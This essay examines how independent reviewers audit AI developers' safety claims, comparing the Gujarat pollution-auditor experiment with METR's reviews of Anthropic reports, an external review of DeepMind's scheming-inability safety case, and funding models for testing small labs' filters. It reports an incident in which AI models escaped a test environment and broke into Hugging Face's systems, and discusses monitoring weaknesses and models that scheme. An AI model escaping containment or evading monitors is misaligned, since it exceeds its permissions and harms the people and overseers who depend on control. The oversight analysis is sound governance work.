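Some conflicts of interest remain. The lab chooses and pays the outsider, who may be a friend or may hope for more work. A fixed fee paid in advance would help, as would a contract that lets the outsider publish without the lab's approval. A bonus for each attack the filter misses would encourage the outsider to look harder for failures, but it would also reward strange prompts that no real attacker would send. An outsider with a competing filter has a reason to be harsh, and a lab that knows this will look for someone gentler.

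The lab also still decides what the filter is for, and so which attacks count. It could hire three outsiders without telling them about one another, then cite only the most favorable report. Contracts that let each outsider publish would make this risky, but only if the filter's buyers see all three reports.

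## Outside reviewers: what they add and whom they depend on

A lab that chooses and pays its own tester gives that tester a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

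### When the factory picks its auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant usually hires an audit firm and pays it directly. The firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends its report to the plant and the regulator.

Plants could shop around for a friendly auditor, even though the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the economists that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

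The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random and changed the arrangement in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
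- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit 29% of the time, and a suspicious number of readings were just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to start receiving reliable reports.

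Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their client, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The experiment measures the effect of the whole package but can't separate the effects of its parts, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together, and its auditor also earned nearly twice the usual fee. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that it helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. So the study doesn't show that paying AI auditors from a common fund would be enough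 to keep them honest.

Pollution auditors also have two advantages over anyone who reviews an AI safety claim. Another engineer can check their readings by measuring the same chimney ten days later, and the regulator can cut off a plant's electricity.

### Right answer, weak argument

The most closely watched reviews of AI safety claims come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026, METR reviewed parts of several reports that Anthropic wrote about the risks of its own models.

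In a May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because evidence from after the release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

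In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

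Independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but reporting only that agreement would leave out most of the findings. The October reviewer's agreement in particular is likely to become outdated soon, because it depends on a limit that Anthropic is working to remove.

The October reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had included in its internal report but withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Checking every published figure would not have revealed this. It is the clearest case so far in AI safety of a reviewer correcting the impression left by selective publication, although readers can't judge the examples for themselves.

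Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The review's harsh wording suggests that the possibility of a veto didn't inhibit the reviewers much. But readers learn that a developer had a veto right only when the developer doesn't use it, because a vetoed review is never published.

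### Six people and a published argument

Outsiders can also find serious gaps without seeing anything private. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, Google DeepMind concluded that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own.

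DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers found the bigger problem in the first step, although most readers would look hardest at the tests in the second. If a model can do severe harm without great stealth, a test showing that it is bad at hiding is weak evidence that the model is safe.

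DeepMind had supported the first step by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people who weren't hiding anything had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed.

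The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. DeepMind could also fairly reply that a model disguising sabotage as an honest mistake would be using stealth. But the model would need much less stealth than a top human spy has, and the safety case rules out only that top level.

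The reviewers had to supply a definition of severe harm because the safety case contained none. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as research. They objected that developers want models to have more situational awareness, because this makes the models more useful, so the safety case should have said what evidence would show that it no longer held.

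The review took six people about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to challenge, which most developers had not done. Checking it still took about four person-months of skilled work, which few readers would probably do unasked.

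### Employee badges and black ink

Some risks depend on what happens inside a company, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring software. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend giving outsiders roughly the access that employees have, usually in the company's own offices. They describe two early attempts, which the table lists alongside the reviews of published or internal reports.

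| What the reviewers examined | People and time | What they could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2025 safety case (review published in April 2026) | Six people, a day a week for three months | Public documents | Almost no contact with the developer |
| Anthropic's August report on misalignment (review published in October) | Three authors, "relatively lightweight" | Anthropic's internal report | No access to the systems it described |
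| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, March | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the monitoring system | Narrow scope |
| An incident at OpenAI, July and August | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | Records of what the agents did | Could not query the model involved or reach the infrastructure data directly |

The lone METR employee at Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses in just three weeks. At OpenAI, the reviewers were investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

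Access has since improved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded assessors. In October, Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR almost the same access as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

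However, Anthropic kept the right to redact and used it heavily. In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized them as development going twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

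METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also said that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this finding, though it was awkward for the company.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove secrets that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, and METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers of Evolv's public report on its weapons scanner had no such warning that information was missing. But greater access can make a review harder to check, because more of the evidence is secret. Readers could at least compare the October review with a long public report, whereas for the November assessment they mostly have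 to decide whether to trust METR.

### Openness or expert judgement

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that reviews based on secret evidence are unavoidable for the most advanced systems. They give three reasons why public transparency can't be enough: companies have legitimate grounds for keeping many details confidential, experts have to interpret what is disclosed, and outsiders are rightly sceptical because they have seen companies in other industries check their own work badly. Many industries deal with this by letting auditors see private records and publish a conclusion, as accountants do.

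Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely largely on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and say nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that review AI systems or might be hired to do so, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. They would benefit if auditing became standard, just as a guardrail vendor would benefit from a test showing that companies need guardrails, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

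Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, disagrees about the order of steps and wants the evidence itself made public first, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards, and people don't have to rely on opaque judgement. Accountants audit against rules that their profession settled long ago, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

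Cotra's argument fits METR's November assessment well. If the evidence supports several readings, a wider group of experts might have found a better one, but redaction prevented them from trying. The argument applies less to a guardrail, because detection rates and false alarm rates are well-defined. A small lab also has few secrets that would speed up a competitor, so its main reason for confidentiality is to keep attacks and private conversations from people who might misuse them.

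### Rules for staying independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has set minimum conditions for credible outside evaluation, covering editorial control, payment and conflicts of interest. Researchers have proposed more detailed rules on the same subjects.

| Danger | Proposed rule | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removes bad findings | The reviewer keeps editorial control, the developer may redact only sensitive information, and the reviewer says whether the redactions matter | Charnock and colleagues |
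| The developer shops for a lenient auditor | Standard terms for every engagement | Brundage and colleagues |
| The reviewer hopes for a job at the developer | A waiting period before moving in either direction | Brundage and colleagues |
| The reviewer has hidden financial ties | Compulsory disclosure | Brundage and colleagues |
| Nobody checks the auditors | An "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation | Brundage and colleagues |
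| A serious finding goes nowhere | A route to the board and, if that fails, to a government body | Charnock and colleagues |

Gujarat already had some rules of this kind. It certified auditors, limited how long they could work for one plant and threatened to decertify dishonest ones, but they still falsely reported compliance 29% of the time. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone repeated the measurements. Of the rules in the table, only the one creating an auditor of auditors comes close to having measurements repeated, and none changes who pays. However, Brundage and colleagues say researchers should urgently look for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure alone is probably the weakest of the six rules, given how little doctors and students discounted what a source with a conflict of interest told them.

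Developers accept outside review in principle but keep control over when it happens. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI promises independent evaluations "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise them "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, has also taken up third-party evaluation as part of managing risk. Charnock and colleagues list objections companies might raise to deeper access: outsiders could learn trade secrets by accident, uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, or take up staff time. They suggest remedies such as supervising the visitors and limiting what they can take off site, which would protect the company's secrets but also make the outsiders easier for the company to control.

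### Friends, clients and owners

A reviewer can depend on a developer without being paid by it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes how outside evaluations usually happen because a developer invited them or commissioned and paid for them. In both cases the developer sets the terms, and evaluators have complained of restricted access and very short deadlines. If an evaluator offends a developer, the developer may not invite them back.

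Reviewing several companies together can weaken each company's hold over its outside reviewers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, and none of them could veto the result. Pulling out of a joint review is also more conspicuous than declining a private one. But METR didn't design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account, and all four took part by choice.

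Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any powers METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

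The reviews that METR published in the following two months count against part of this criticism, because an organisation doing Anthropic a favour would be unlikely to call its report far from adequate. The criticism of METR's limited powers is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't compel it to do anything, and readers can't tell what a less friendly reviewer would have concluded from the redacted evidence. A reviewer who knew nobody at Anthropic might be no better, since few people understand these systems well and many of them know one another.

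A reviewer depends more fully on a company that owns it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software lets developers test AI applications for security flaws. Similarly, Check Point owns Lakera, which makes the PINT benchmark. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a test by a company's subsidiary is a first-party test, so a change of owner can make a third-party test first-party even if its code stays the same.

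Such a purchase may improve the owner's products, and anyone can still inspect a test whose code is public. The risk is that the new owner will favour itself in later choices, such as which attacks to add and whose weaknesses to publicise. A customer who relies on a testing tool should therefore check who owns it now, since it may have earned its reputation under a different owner. Close partnerships raise a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, which will presumably find it harder to criticise Anthropic than Anthropic's competitors.

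### Who would review a four-person lab?

Nearly all of this effort goes to a few very large companies. The new audit law in Illinois covers only large frontier developers, and METR has little reason to spend three weeks on a filter that protects a few shopping websites. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that outside verification should also cover ordinary AI products, depending on how people use them. Not every product needs verification, and it matters more for a filter on a medical chatbot than for the same filter on an email-drafting tool.

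The cost depends heavily on the kind of review. The six people who examined DeepMind's safety case worked about 78 days between them (6 × 13 weeks). At the $800 a day assumed earlier for a security expert, that comes to about $62,000, which a small lab is unlikely to have. The one-week test with 300 new attack prompts would cost about $4,000.

The lab could pay the $4,000 itself, but then it would also choose the tester, as the plants in Gujarat did. Its customers would have better motives. If 20 of them shared the cost, each would pay $200, much less than a bad filter might cost them. But each would prefer the others to pay, and they may not know one another. One large customer might pay for the whole test and then keep the result private, since it has no reason to help its competitors choose a filter.

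If the lab is a nonprofit, a donor is better placed to arrange outside testing. A foundation that gives a lab $100,000 could hold back 4% to pay a tester it chooses, and require publication of the results. Although donors like good news about their grants, a foundation that funds many labs also needs accurate results to decide which ones to fund again.

For companies, the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat scheme would be a common fund, an idea that *Key Institutional Considerations* explores for AI evaluation generally. Suppose 100 small vendors each paid $1,000 a year, giving the fund $100,000, enough for 25 one-week tests. Its managers would choose 25 vendors by lot, assign testers at random and publish every result. Each vendor would have a 25% chance of being tested each year. In the earlier example, inflating a score stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 10%, so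 the fund would deter it if tests exposed more than 40% of inflated scores.

Vendors with poor filters would stay out of a voluntary fund. That might not matter much, because membership would cost only $1,000 a year. Few vendors could credibly say they stayed out to save money, so buyers could suspect that their filters were poor. It would matter if buyers had never heard of the fund, or if most good vendors didn't join either. Someone would also have to start the fund and persuade the first few vendors to join before membership meant anything to buyers. An insurer or a large customer could do this by asking every vendor for proof of membership.

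Updates add to the expense. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that a finding apply only to the version the evaluators examined. A lab that changes its filter every two weeks would need 26 tests a year, or $104,000 at the full price. The tester could avoid most of that cost by keeping the 300 prompts secret and running each new version on them, which takes minutes once the equipment is set up. To stop the lab from gradually tuning its filter to the scores, the tester could report only whether the new version did clearly worse than the last one, and replace the prompts once a year.
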